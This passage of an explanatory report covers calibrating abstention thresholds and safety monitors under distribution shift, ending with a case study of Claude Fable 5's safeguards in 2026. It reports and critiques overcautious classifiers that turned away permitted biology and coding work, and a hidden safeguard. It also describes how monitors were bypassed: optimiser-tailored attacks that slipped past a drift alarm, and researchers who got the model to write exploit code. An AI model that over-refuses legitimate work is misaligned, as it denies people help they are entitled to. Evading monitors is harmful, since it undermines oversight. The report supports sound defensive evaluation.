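| Risk score, threshold from familiar data | 4 of 27 | 35% | 6 of 27 | 61% |
| Risk score, threshold from familiar and proxy data | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Risk score, stricter of the familiar and proxy thresholds | 3 of 27 | 35% | 2 of 27 | 52% |

A better score helped more than better data for setting the threshold, at least on the smaller model. One likely reason is that a top probability of 0.6 means something different with four options than with 77, and the risk score adjusts for the number of options. Pooling the proxy data with the familiar data did not consistently change the number of failures. Using the stricter of two separate thresholds led to the fewest failures, but Saeed and colleagues found that rule after seeing the results and say it needs confirming.

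The rules are less dependable than the counts suggest, because a system that answers nothing cannot exceed its error target. In a follow-up test, the risk score with the pooled threshold allowed no answers on two of the datasets. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, it let the smaller model answer 18% of the questions, and 27% of those answers were wrong. The larger model answered 67%, and 16% of those answers were wrong. MMLU questions look much like the familiar ones, and the models often gave wrong answers to them with high confidence.

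Sometimes no threshold would have worked. On the two datasets with the most options, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts that the calibration data do not cover, so they count failures instead.

### Abstaining on whatever looks unfamiliar

Abstaining on every input that differs from the training data is simpler, but it is too cautious when the model can handle many of those inputs. BERT answered 40% to 48% of the questions correctly in four of the five unfamiliar datasets that Kamath and colleagues used. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) tested filters that reject unfamiliar text in machine translation, with the threshold set to let at least 80% of familiar text through. It found that these filters can discard sentences that the model translates well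 and keep ones that it translates badly.

Combining unfamiliarity with other signals can also backfire. When Saeed and colleagues added it to their risk score, the number of tests over target, summed over three target levels, rose from 16 to 20 on the smaller model and from 9 to 19 on the larger one. The score had been fitted on two proxy tasks where unfamiliar inputs usually led to wrong answers. This pattern held on only some of the new datasets, and unfamiliarity did not flag MMLU.

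### How often a rule has to abstain

Some error targets are out of reach unless the system abstains a great deal. Let μ be the model's error on all questions, α the target, and p the coverage. At most αp of all questions can get a wrong answer. Even if the model would have been wrong on every question it skips, those account for at most 1 − p. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which means that the system must abstain on at least

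(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this formula as a check to run before any calibration. In the invented new domain, where μ is 40%, a 5% target requires abstaining on at least 37% of questions, and only a perfect confidence score could manage with so little. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the models in Kotte's study were wrong 80% of the time, so a 10% target would leave at most 22% of the queries with an answer.

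Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's overall error was above the error target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A developer without labels from the target domain can at least compute the formula for each stand-in domain. If the result is 60% in several of them, a better threshold will not make the product viable.

An error limit needs to be paired with a minimum coverage, because a system can meet the limit by abstaining on nearly everything, as Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certify or Refuse*. Saeed and colleagues saw this with a 5% target. Rules calibrated only on familiar data answered almost nothing in the new domains and so had almost no failures. Liu and colleagues' procedure certifies a system only if it can certify both the error and the coverage. It assumes covariate shift and uses unlabelled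 target questions. When they tried it with SQuAD as the source and news articles as the target, it did not certify the system. They later estimated that the model could not reach the required coverage at the permitted error.

### Questions with no right answer

Confidence scores are even less reliable for unanswerable questions. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator scored 54.0% at identifying such questions in a later version of SQuAD, where giving the same verdict every time would have scored 48.9%. Saeed and colleagues made questions unanswerable by removing the correct option from the list. With the pooled threshold, the smaller model still answered 64% of the time and the larger one 83%.

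Chatbots often answer or abstain without an explicit threshold. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Others rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. A language model labeled each reply as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

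Models did almost perfectly on one dataset of questions with no known answer, but almost never abstained on a dataset of medical questions that left out necessary details. Success with one kind of unanswerable question is therefore weak evidence of success with another. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they abstained less even on mathematics and science questions. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

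The models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have some internal signal of whether a problem can be solved but fail to act on it. A separate mechanism that reads those signals might catch questions that the model should have declined, although its threshold would have the same problems in a new domain.

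### Stopping an answer while the model is writing it

A system can also start an answer and withdraw it if something goes wrong. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compares ways to decide when to stop. In each, a second model scores how likely the text is to be correct or safe after every step. The simplest monitor raises an alarm the first time this score falls below a fixed threshold. The researchers set the threshold in two ways, with conformal risk control, which limits the false alarm rate on average, and with a confidence bound, which limits it with a chosen probability.

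The alternatives were two sequential tests. After each step, both estimate how much more likely the scores so far would be if the answer were bad than if it were good. One raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false alarm rate. The other sets its limit from additional examples of good answers.

On mathematics problems, the fixed thresholds caught about as many wrong answers as the sequential tests, but earlier, after roughly half of the text. The fixed thresholds also kept false alarms within the chosen limits. The sequential test with the 1/α rule exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on one of the two models, perhaps because it has to estimate the ratio from data. On harmful conversations, a sequential test caught the most in one dataset, and the fixed thresholds caught the most in the other.

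The quality of the score made a larger difference. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, monitors that used a specialised checker caught over 90% of the wrong mathematical answers, while those that used the writing model's own word probabilities caught about half. Detection of harmful text was nearly perfect on the dataset whose training examples had been used to build the checker, and stayed below 80% on the other dataset, where the checker was a general-purpose guard model.

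These results support using one calibrated threshold only when the calibration and deployment conditions match. The guarantee requires labelled calibration data "drawn exchangeably from the same distribution as the deployment data", and the experiments did not test a threshold in a new domain. The same method can limit missed detections instead of false alarms if the developer has labelled unsafe examples. By its formula, a 5% limit on misses requires at least 19 such examples, even if the monitor catches them all. Developers can easily find 19 old attacks, but the limit then applies only to attacks from the same source.

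## Correcting a threshold once target traffic arrives

After launch, the developer has thousands of real cases but no labels for them. The developer can use the scores of these cases to detect that the traffic differs from the calibration set. Correcting for the difference using these scores also requires an assumption about its cause, and the developer needs labels to check that assumption.

### Converting scores to a new base rate

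Developers often train a monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, although harm is rare in use. Anyone who reads the monitor's score as a probability will then greatly overestimate the danger. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard correction, which assumes label shift. If p is the score, π the share of harmful cases in the training data and π′ their share in the target conditions, the corrected probability is

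p × (π′/π) / [p × (π′/π) + (1 − p) × (1 − π′)/(1 − π)].

The arithmetic is easier with odds. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that the message is harmful. Before anyone reads the message, the odds are 1 to 1 if half of all messages are harmful, and 1 to 99 if 1% are. Going from 50% harmful to 1% therefore divides the odds by 99, so 9 to 1 becomes 9 to 99, a probability of about 0.083.

| Score learned at 50% harmful | If 10% are harmful | If 1% are harmful | If 0.01% are harmful |
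|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.091 |

The correction never changes how a monitor ranks messages, so it cannot make the monitor better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. Under label shift, the false-positive rate at any threshold stays the same, so a developer who set the threshold from a false-positive budget may not need to change it. But a developer who wants to block only messages that are more likely harmful than not has to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 when the share of harmful messages falls from 50% to 1%. This adjustment requires scores that were accurate probabilities in the training conditions, and raw scores often are not.

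### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

The developer rarely knows π′, but under label shift the flag rate reveals it. The monitor flags a share TPR of the harmful messages and a share FPR of the harmless ones, so the flag rate is π′ × TPR + (1 − π′) × FPR. Solving for π′ gives

π′ = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In an invented example, a monitor has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2%, and it flags 3% of the new traffic. The estimated share of harmful messages is 1/78, or about 1.3%.

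The calculation also works for more than two classes. Epidemiologists used the same estimator in 1966, and Saerens and colleagues described it as the standard procedure. Lipton and colleagues later proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the data grow, even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated. The proof requires label shift, source examples of every class that occurs in the target conditions, and a classifier that responds differently to different classes. For a monitor, the last condition means that the TPR and FPR must differ. The estimate becomes very noisy when they are close.

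Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the scores themselves instead of a yes-or-no flag:

1. Start with the share of harmful cases in the training data.
2. Convert every new score to that share with the formula above.
3. Average the converted scores, and take the average as the new share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the share stops changing.

Suppose a monitor trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples gives a score of 0.9 to 20 of 100 new messages and 0.1 to the other 80. The average score is 26% after the first round, 18% after the second and 15% after the third, and it settles at 12.5%. The flag-rate formula gives the same answer, because these scores, if accurate, imply a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%.

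Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with a network trained on classes of equal size. When the true share of one class was 20%, their method estimated 21.4% and the flag-rate method 24.2%. When it was 10%, the estimates were 14.7% and 18.1%. Correcting the scores with an estimated share still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% when the true share was 10%, compared with 94.0% when the true share was used. But both methods overestimated more as the class became rarer, and the experiment stopped at 10%, far above the share of harmful messages in the traffic most monitors will handle.

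### A rise in flags without any harm

The invented monitor's 3% flag rate could also come from a change in its FPR. If the new users ask more alarming-sounding questions and this raises the FPR from 2% to 3%, the monitor will flag 3% of the traffic even when none of it is harmful. The formula will still return 1.3%, because it uses the old FPR.

| Invented example: the monitor flags 3% | Harmful messages | Precision |
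|---|---|---|
| The FPR is still 2% | 1.3% | 34% |
| The FPR has drifted to 3% | None | 0% |

As in the earlier example of the computer-security students, the two explanations call for opposite responses. Statistical tests for label shift don't establish which explanation is correct. Lipton and colleagues test whether the classifier's outputs have changed, and Saerens and colleagues test whether a new base rate fits the scores better than the old one. Both tests assume label shift, so a drifting FPR can also trigger them. Sometimes the formula gives an impossible estimate. If the same monitor flagged only 1.5% of the traffic, the estimated share of harmful messages would be −0.6%, so the assumed FPR must be too high for this traffic.

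The estimate can be poor even if the FPR doesn't drift. If the developer measured the 2% on 1,000 harmless examples, the true share of harmful messages could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.4% because of sampling error alone. The problem is much worse for the invented service with 100 harmful messages in a million, whose monitor has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. Harmful messages raise its flag rate by only 0.009 percentage points, and measuring the FPR with a standard error half that size would take about five million harmless examples from the same traffic.

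### Estimating accuracy without labels

Instead of asking how much harm there is, a developer can ask how often the mechanism is wrong. Garg and colleagues proposed a simple method called average thresholded confidence:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled source data that it was not trained on.
2. Find the confidence level that the same share of those source cases falls below.
3. Count the share of target cases below that level, and use it as the estimated error rate.

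For example, a model might get 80 of 1,000 source cases wrong, and 80 source cases might have a confidence below 0.7. If 150 of 1,000 target cases fall below 0.7, the method estimates a 15% error rate on the target cases. The 80 low-confidence source cases don't have to be the ones the model got wrong, because only the two counts have to match.

On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The shifts included noisy pictures, newly collected versions of old datasets and subgroups that were absent from training. But nothing guarantees that the right confidence level stays the same in the target conditions, and the impossibility proof described earlier applies to this method too.

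For a safety mechanism, the method's worst case is an attack that the monitor confidently rates as harmless. The method counts each such attack as a correct answer because it scores above the confidence level, so a successful attack could raise the estimated accuracy. When harm is rare, even a perfect estimate of accuracy gives almost no information about how many harmful cases the monitor misses.

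The suitability filter, from Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, answers a narrower question: has accuracy fallen by more than some margin, such as three percentage points? It works as follows:

1. On labelled source data, train a small model to predict whether the classifier's answer is right. Its inputs are 12 features of the classifier's output, such as the highest probability and the gap between the top two.
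2. Use this model to estimate the classifier's accuracy on a separate source test set and on the unlabelled target cases.
3. Test the hypothesis that target accuracy is lower by more than the margin. If the data reject it, call the classifier suitable. Otherwise, call the result inconclusive.

The burden of proof is on the classifier, which suits a safety mechanism. Too little data leads to "inconclusive" and not to approval.

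Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments with a classifier that identifies land use in satellite images, where the new images may come from other years or regions. They allowed no drop in accuracy. The filter never approved the classifier in the 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than three points, but it sometimes wrongly approved it when the drop was smaller. When accuracy had risen by more than three points, the filter approved the classifier at least 80% of the time.

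The statistical guarantee holds only if the correctness model is about as well calibrated on target cases as on source cases, and nobody can check that without target labels. Pouget and colleagues therefore suggest periodically labelling a small target sample and adjusting the margin by the difference between the two estimation errors. In an invented example, the filter estimates 90% accuracy on the source test set, where the actual accuracy is 91%, and 88% on a target sample, where accuracy measured from the labels is 82%. The filter's estimate is one point too low on the source and six points too high on the target, so a margin of three points becomes 3 − 1 − 6 = −4. The classifier now passes only if its estimated target accuracy is at least four points above its estimated source accuracy. A developer with these labels already knows that accuracy fell by nine points on the sample, so the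 adjustment is mainly useful for later batches.

The experiments did not use this adjustment. For the dataset closest to a safety monitor, online comments labelled for toxicity, they used only user data from the same source as the training data. The filter handles covariate shift but not label shift, and it assumes that the users who supply the target cases are not trying to fool it. Pouget and colleagues add that average accuracy is the wrong measure for safety-critical uses where the worst cases matter.

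### Alarms for drift

The methods above analyse a batch of traffic, whereas a drift alarm monitors the scores continuously and alerts the developer when they stop resembling the reference data. Leong (2026) tested one on four safety classifiers in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models trained as guards, while DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are smaller classifiers.

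The alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number of reference scores. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each group at or below that score. The largest gap between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. Leong set the gap that triggers the alarm by running 50 streams of harmless prompts, recording the largest gap in each, and taking the 97th percentile.

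Each of 800 trials consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, which included paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish, and published jailbreaks. A trial succeeded if the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream with no change, and 86.8% of trials did. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm took about 40 prompts on average to react. It eventually went off in all 800 trials, so the failures were all false alarms.

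These trials were much easier than real monitoring because the traffic changed from entirely harmless to mostly harmful at a single moment. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, new prompts had to make up 20% of the traffic before the KS alarm detected the change in at least 80% of streams. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 prompts to detect the change. In the invented service, one message in 10,000 is harmful, which is far too small a share for either method to detect.

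The alarm also does not indicate whether a change is dangerous. One set of new prompts hid harmful passages in long harmless texts, but the software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters. As a result, the classifiers received only harmless text for 200 of the 300 prompts, and the alarm still went off.

The opposite failure, missing a real change, is more serious. Leong collected 22 attacks that an optimiser had tailored to DeBERTa. DeBERTa scored most of them like ordinary harmless prompts, so the alarm on its scores missed the change in 38 of 40 trials. Llama Guard scored the same attacks as more dangerous, and its alarm caught them in 14 of 40 trials. An alarm based on a monitor's own scores is weakest against attacks which that monitor scores as harmless, so there is good reason to track a second classifier's scores too.

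Ordinary variety in prompts is enough to cause false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture from five sources, including computer code, creative writing and long conversations, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm's threshold on a representative sample of the mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%. So the alarm itself needs calibration, and a developer who sets its threshold before launch should expect to reset it soon afterwards. CUSUM may be worse. In one run on mixed traffic it raised false alarms on every stream, but in another run of nominally the same experiment its false-alarm rate was 6.6%, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

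### Reweighting the calibration set

Once an alarm has gone off, the developer can try to correct the threshold with importance weights, which count each source example according to how much more common it is in the target conditions. Weighted conformal prediction applies these weights to the calibration set. The developer then finds the threshold that flags 5% of the set's total weight, rather than 5% of its examples.

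Suppose the weights are 0.25 for short prompts and 4 for long ones, as in the earlier invented example. Of 100 harmless calibration prompts, 80 are short and 20 are long, and the current threshold flags one short prompt and four long ones. These are 5% of the prompts but carry 16.25% of the weight, so the expected FPR is 16.25% when 80% of the traffic is long. To bring the FPR down to 5%, the threshold may flag at most one long prompt and four short ones. The full method also gives the new case its own weight, and it restores the conformal guarantee if the weights are correct and the change in traffic is a covariate shift.

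Estimated weights have done much less well. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) used sets of plausible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They tested the sets on corrupted photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and on iWildCam, the wildlife photographs mentioned earlier.

| Share of sets with the right label, 90% target | Mild corruption | Severe corruption | iWildCam |
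|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.7% | 29.8% | 79.6% |
| Estimated importance weights | 84.0% | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Optimal transport | 94.8% | 84.0% | 88.2% |

The last row is their own method. The right label of a target image is unknown, but the image's score must be one of the scores the model gives to the possible labels. The method uses this to build an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the target scores, then picks weights that bring the calibration scores close to both. Unlike importance weighting, it doesn't assume covariate shift, and it worked about as well when the researchers also changed how common each class was.

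The improvement came with much larger sets, which under severe corruption grew from about 3 labels to 266 on average. An abstention rule that answers only when one label remains would hardly ever answer, although that may be the right behaviour for a model that can no longer recognise the pictures. Correia and Louizos also warn that reweighting can make results worse when the data have changed little, so they advise checking for a shift first.

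Leong's experiments show how importance weights can fail without any visible error. The software trained a simple classifier to tell source prompts from target prompts and converted its outputs into weights between 0.1 and 10. Its inputs were the safety classifiers' internal features, which contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers per prompt. With that many features and only a few hundred prompts to learn from, the simple classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. It scored every calibration prompt as completely unlike the target traffic, so each one got the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the correction had no effect.

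The weights came out equal for three of the four classifiers, on all three types of shift that Leong tried. A low effective sample size is normally a sign of trouble, but here it was at its maximum of 300, because it is highest when all weights are equal. Compressing the features to 32 numbers made the weights vary again, but compressing them to 128 did not. With 32 numbers, the share of prediction sets containing the right label on the published jailbreaks rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

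Those improvements should be interpreted with some caution. All of the calibration prompts were harmless and all of the target prompts counted as harmful, which is not covariate shift alone, so the theory behind the weights doesn't apply. Leong also did not measure how large the sets became. The diagnosis of the collapse doesn't depend on this. Leong checked it by splitting a single set of harmless prompts at random and asking the same software to tell the halves apart. It was right on 94% of the prompts it had trained on and no better than chance on others. A developer can run this check before trusting any weights, and can also count how many weights are at the minimum.

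Gal, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Shared Feature Representation in Cross-Domain Alignment of Decision Thresholds*, instead try to keep the old threshold usable when a model moves between hospitals. They use unlabelled target records to learn features shared by both hospitals' data, so that a given probability has roughly the same meaning in both. They report better-aligned thresholds on several clinical tasks. Like other methods that make two datasets look alike, this one can match the wrong groups of patients, and that error can't be detected from the unlabelled records.

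### Resetting the threshold on harmless target cases

If the developer can collect harmless cases from the target traffic, they can use those cases to reset the threshold by the procedure described earlier, without estimating weights. This reliably corrects the FPR, but a study of models that read both images and text shows that it may achieve little else.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, studied requests whose safety depends on a picture. Asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and harmful if the food is spoiled. They trained linear probes on the internal states of two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, using one benchmark of such requests. They set each threshold to give a false positive rate of 5% and then applied the probe to a second benchmark.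 Two models, four layers and both directions of transfer gave 16 combinations.

The FPR on the new benchmark was between 1.7% and 13.6% in one direction and between 55% and 79.5% in the other. After the researchers reset each threshold on harmless examples from the new benchmark, all 16 rates were between 4.2% and 5.1%. They tested the thresholds on the same examples they had used to set them, so the rates were bound to be close to 5% and would vary more on a new sample.

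| Mean over eight combinations per model | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| FPR with the old threshold | 35.2% | 33.6% |
| FPR after the reset | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Harmful cases caught after the reset | 12.9% | 7.0% |
| Harmful cases caught with the best threshold for a 5% FPR | 13.2% | 7.3% |

The second model's probes caught barely more than 5% of the harmful cases, which is what a monitor would catch by flagging 5% of all cases at random. A threshold chosen with the target labels would have done almost no better, as the last row shows, so the reset did not cause the poor result. The probes no longer reliably ranked harmful cases above harmless ones, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.67 on the new benchmark, and changing the threshold cannot correct the ranking.

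The old threshold had hidden this weakness. In the worst case, it caught 91% of the harmful requests but also flagged 79.5% of the harmless ones, so a developer who looked only at detection would have thought it worked well. Probes trained on the target benchmark caught 30% to 41% of harmful cases at an FPR similar to that of the moved threshold, when no picture appeared in both training and test. This detection rate is still poor, but it is several times better than moving the threshold achieved. Training such probes requires labelled harmful examples from the target.

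Zhang and colleagues say the reset repairs only the threshold. A developer who resets the threshold should measure the TPR before and after. If the TPR falls to near the FPR, the product needs a new detector.

### When to buy labels

Some questions can be answered with very few labels. In the example of the monitor that flags 3% of its traffic, about 34% of the flagged messages are harmful under one explanation and none are under the other. If the first is true, a reviewer who reads 20 randomly chosen flagged messages has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding nothing harmful. The reviewer can therefore tell the two explanations apart in an afternoon, which is impossible from unlabelled messages alone, even a million of them. A developer should review a sample like this whenever the flag rate moves or a drift alarm goes off, before changing the threshold.

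The developer can measure the monitor's precision from flagged messages, but not how many violations it misses. User reports don't supply that number either. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that people under-report many harms and don't report forbidden content that they went looking for. The developer therefore has to label some of the messages that the monitor let through.

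When harm is rare, it is more efficient to divide the traffic into groups and read more heavily where harm is likely than to read unflagged messages at random. Reviewers label a random sample from each group. Each labelled message also represents some of the unread messages in its group, so if reviewers read one message in 40, each harmful message they find counts as 40.

In this invented example, reviewers label 5,000 of a week's million messages. A second monitor, built differently from the first, picks out the suspicious messages among those that the first one passed:

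| Invented example: group | Messages | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Not flagged, but suspicious to the second monitor | 80,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 800 |
| All the rest | 900,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 450 |

The monitor flagged 6,000 of an estimated 7,250 harmful messages, so its TPR is about 83%. Its precision is 30%, and its FPR is about 1.4%. The developer can use the same labels to estimate the TPR at any other threshold, because every labelled message has a score.

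Reading the last group is tedious, but reviewers need to label some of it because it contains any attack that fools both monitors, and the estimate would otherwise count none of its harmful messages. This group also causes most of the uncertainty. The reviewers found one harmful message among 2,000, which is compatible with anything from about 11 to 2,500 in the whole group, so the TPR could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. Even if they had found none, the group could still have held about 1,350. In the next round, the developer should label fewer flagged messages and more from this group.

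Language models can make labelling on this scale affordable. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes a production system in which a language model labels the samples using instructions that experts have reviewed. Staff keep checking the model against a set of cases with known answers. Labelling was about 15 times faster than human review alone and cost less than a tenth as much, with decisions of similar quality.

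Similar average quality may not be enough for the last group. If the labelling model wrongly calls one harmless message in 1,000 harmful, it will add about 900 nonexistent misses to that group's estimate, twice the 450 in the table. A person should therefore check every sampled message from the group that the model labels harmful, about three in a sample of 2,000. The opposite mistake is harder to find, because an attack that both the labelling model and the monitor overlook will be missing from the estimate too. People therefore also need to read some of the messages the model labelled harmless.

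## AI safeguards launched before their traffic was known

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards it considered too strict, and loosened them over the following months. OpenAI and a team at IBM have also published figures on how safety classifiers performed on real uploads or chat logs. Anthropic's figures are mostly about false alarms. The IBM team also counted misses, which were the larger problem.

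### Claude Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 differed in having classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

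Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes these safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal". Early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. In biology and chemistry, the company hardly tried to separate harmful requests from harmless ones and let most requests fall back.

Before launch, Anthropic focused on making the classifiers hard to bypass. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model respond as if it had no safeguards, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another external partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, whether or not the requests used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Ordinary users soon ran into the filters, and the Interconnects newsletter article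 *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* observed that examples were already spreading online and that the filters appeared quite sensitive.

On 12 June, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. The earlier perfect result on 30 public techniques was not evidence that the safeguards would block this one.

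*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that access returned on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had trained an additional classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure is the true positive rate for a single known attack. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

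On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's own testing. People who ask about lab results, symptoms or coursework should now usually get an answer from Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

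Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* repeats the 85% figure for biology and adds that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The 60% figure applies only to some users and is presumably measured against a rate that the July classifier had already raised, so it doesn't show whether programmers had fewer interruptions in September than in June.

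### A higher threshold, a new policy or a better classifier

A developer can reduce fallbacks in three ways, which have different effects on misses:

- **Raise the threshold.** The scores and the rules stay the same, and misses either stay level or rise.
- **Rewrite the policy.** Some requests no longer count as ones to block. Both error rates change, even if the classifier gives every request the same score as before.
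- **Retrain the classifier.** The scores themselves change, so false alarms and misses can both fall, or one can fall at the expense of the other.

Anthropic's August update combined the second and third. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what it should block, and described the permitted uses in detail. They asked internal and external experts for comments, generated training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research. An illustration in the announcement shows the boundary shifting towards the harmful end. Anthropic attributes this to the classifier becoming better at telling similar requests apart, although the shift looks like a higher threshold.

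The policy also determines what counts as a mistake, because Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the policy's scope. Dual-use research is within the scope, so when a vaccine researcher asks about virology and gets the weaker model, Anthropic can count the flag as correct. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, lists biology, but not cybersecurity, among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Biology's rate can be low even if the classifiers turn away nearly every legitimate virologist. When Anthropic stops a request before any output, it charges the customer if the request is in a listed category and waives the charge otherwise.

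The 85% figure doesn't measure misses. In a hypothetical example, the launch classifier flags 10,000 biology requests a week, 20 of them from people planning harm. After an 85% cut, it flags 1,500. The percentage would be the same whether those 1,500 included all 20 dangerous requests or only five. Anthropic describes its check for misses but gives no rate.

The launch figure of under 5% of sessions is also an average over very different users. If 3% of sessions were about biology and nearly all of them fell back, the average could stay below 5% while biologists could hardly use the model. Some of those biologists would then take their questions elsewhere, and the fallback rate would drop even though the classifier had not improved. A developer who tunes on traffic collected after a strict launch is therefore using data that underrepresents the users the safeguard treated worst.

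### The argument for starting strict

Anthropic's argument is mainly about unequal costs. If p is the chance that a request is harmful, c_M the cost of answering a harmful request and c_F the cost of turning away a harmless one, then blocking is worthwhile when

p > c_F / (c_F + c_M).

Suppose that answering one harmful request does as much damage as 10,000 needless refusals. The developer should then refuse any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. If the developer instead falls back to a weaker model, and a needless fallback does only a tenth as much damage as a needless refusal, the threshold drops to about 1 in 100,000. The fallback therefore makes a strict threshold easier to defend, provided that the weaker model can't help with the harmful task.

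The company says that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that its assessments showed Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor. It adds that the alternative to broad blocking was to delay the model's release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology.

Users mostly dispute c_F. For someone debugging a program, a fallback may mean a worse answer in the middle of a long task, and for a drug developer it removes the reason for choosing the model. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. According to the help page for Opus, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so a user may have done little to cause a fallback. The weaker model then stays selected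 for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

The published evidence supports a strict start for a period of weeks, but the case weakens with time. The August update suggests that a large share of the biology fallbacks had added little safety, because Anthropic was willing to drop them after rewriting its rules. Users could reasonably ask why it hadn't written those exceptions before launch. Anthropic answers that good classifiers take repeated rounds of tuning and testing against jailbreaks. That is plausible, but without a miss rate for either version, nobody outside the company can judge how much protection the broad one provided.

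### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, for requests related to developing the most advanced language models. It acted without notifying users. Within days, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised: "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic also warned of more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

The programmer Simon Willison quotes a fuller explanation from Anthropic's account for developers. A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, so the company could launch sooner with very few false positives.

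The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Someone who can see when a request is blocked can reword it until it goes through, and so learn where the boundary is. The developer then needs to block requests close to the harmful ones as well, which catches harmless requests. If the safeguard gives no sign that it has acted, the person doesn't know which attempts failed.

But secrecy also removes a source of labels, because users can't report a false positive they can't see. A user who gets a poor answer may blame the model or the question instead. The people affected therefore couldn't check the claim that there were very few false positives. Interconnects distinguished between visible and hidden filters, as Anthropic eventually did. It considered the visible ones frustrating but defensible, and called the hidden one the damaging part of the launch. Willison would have preferred the company to drop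 this category of refusals.

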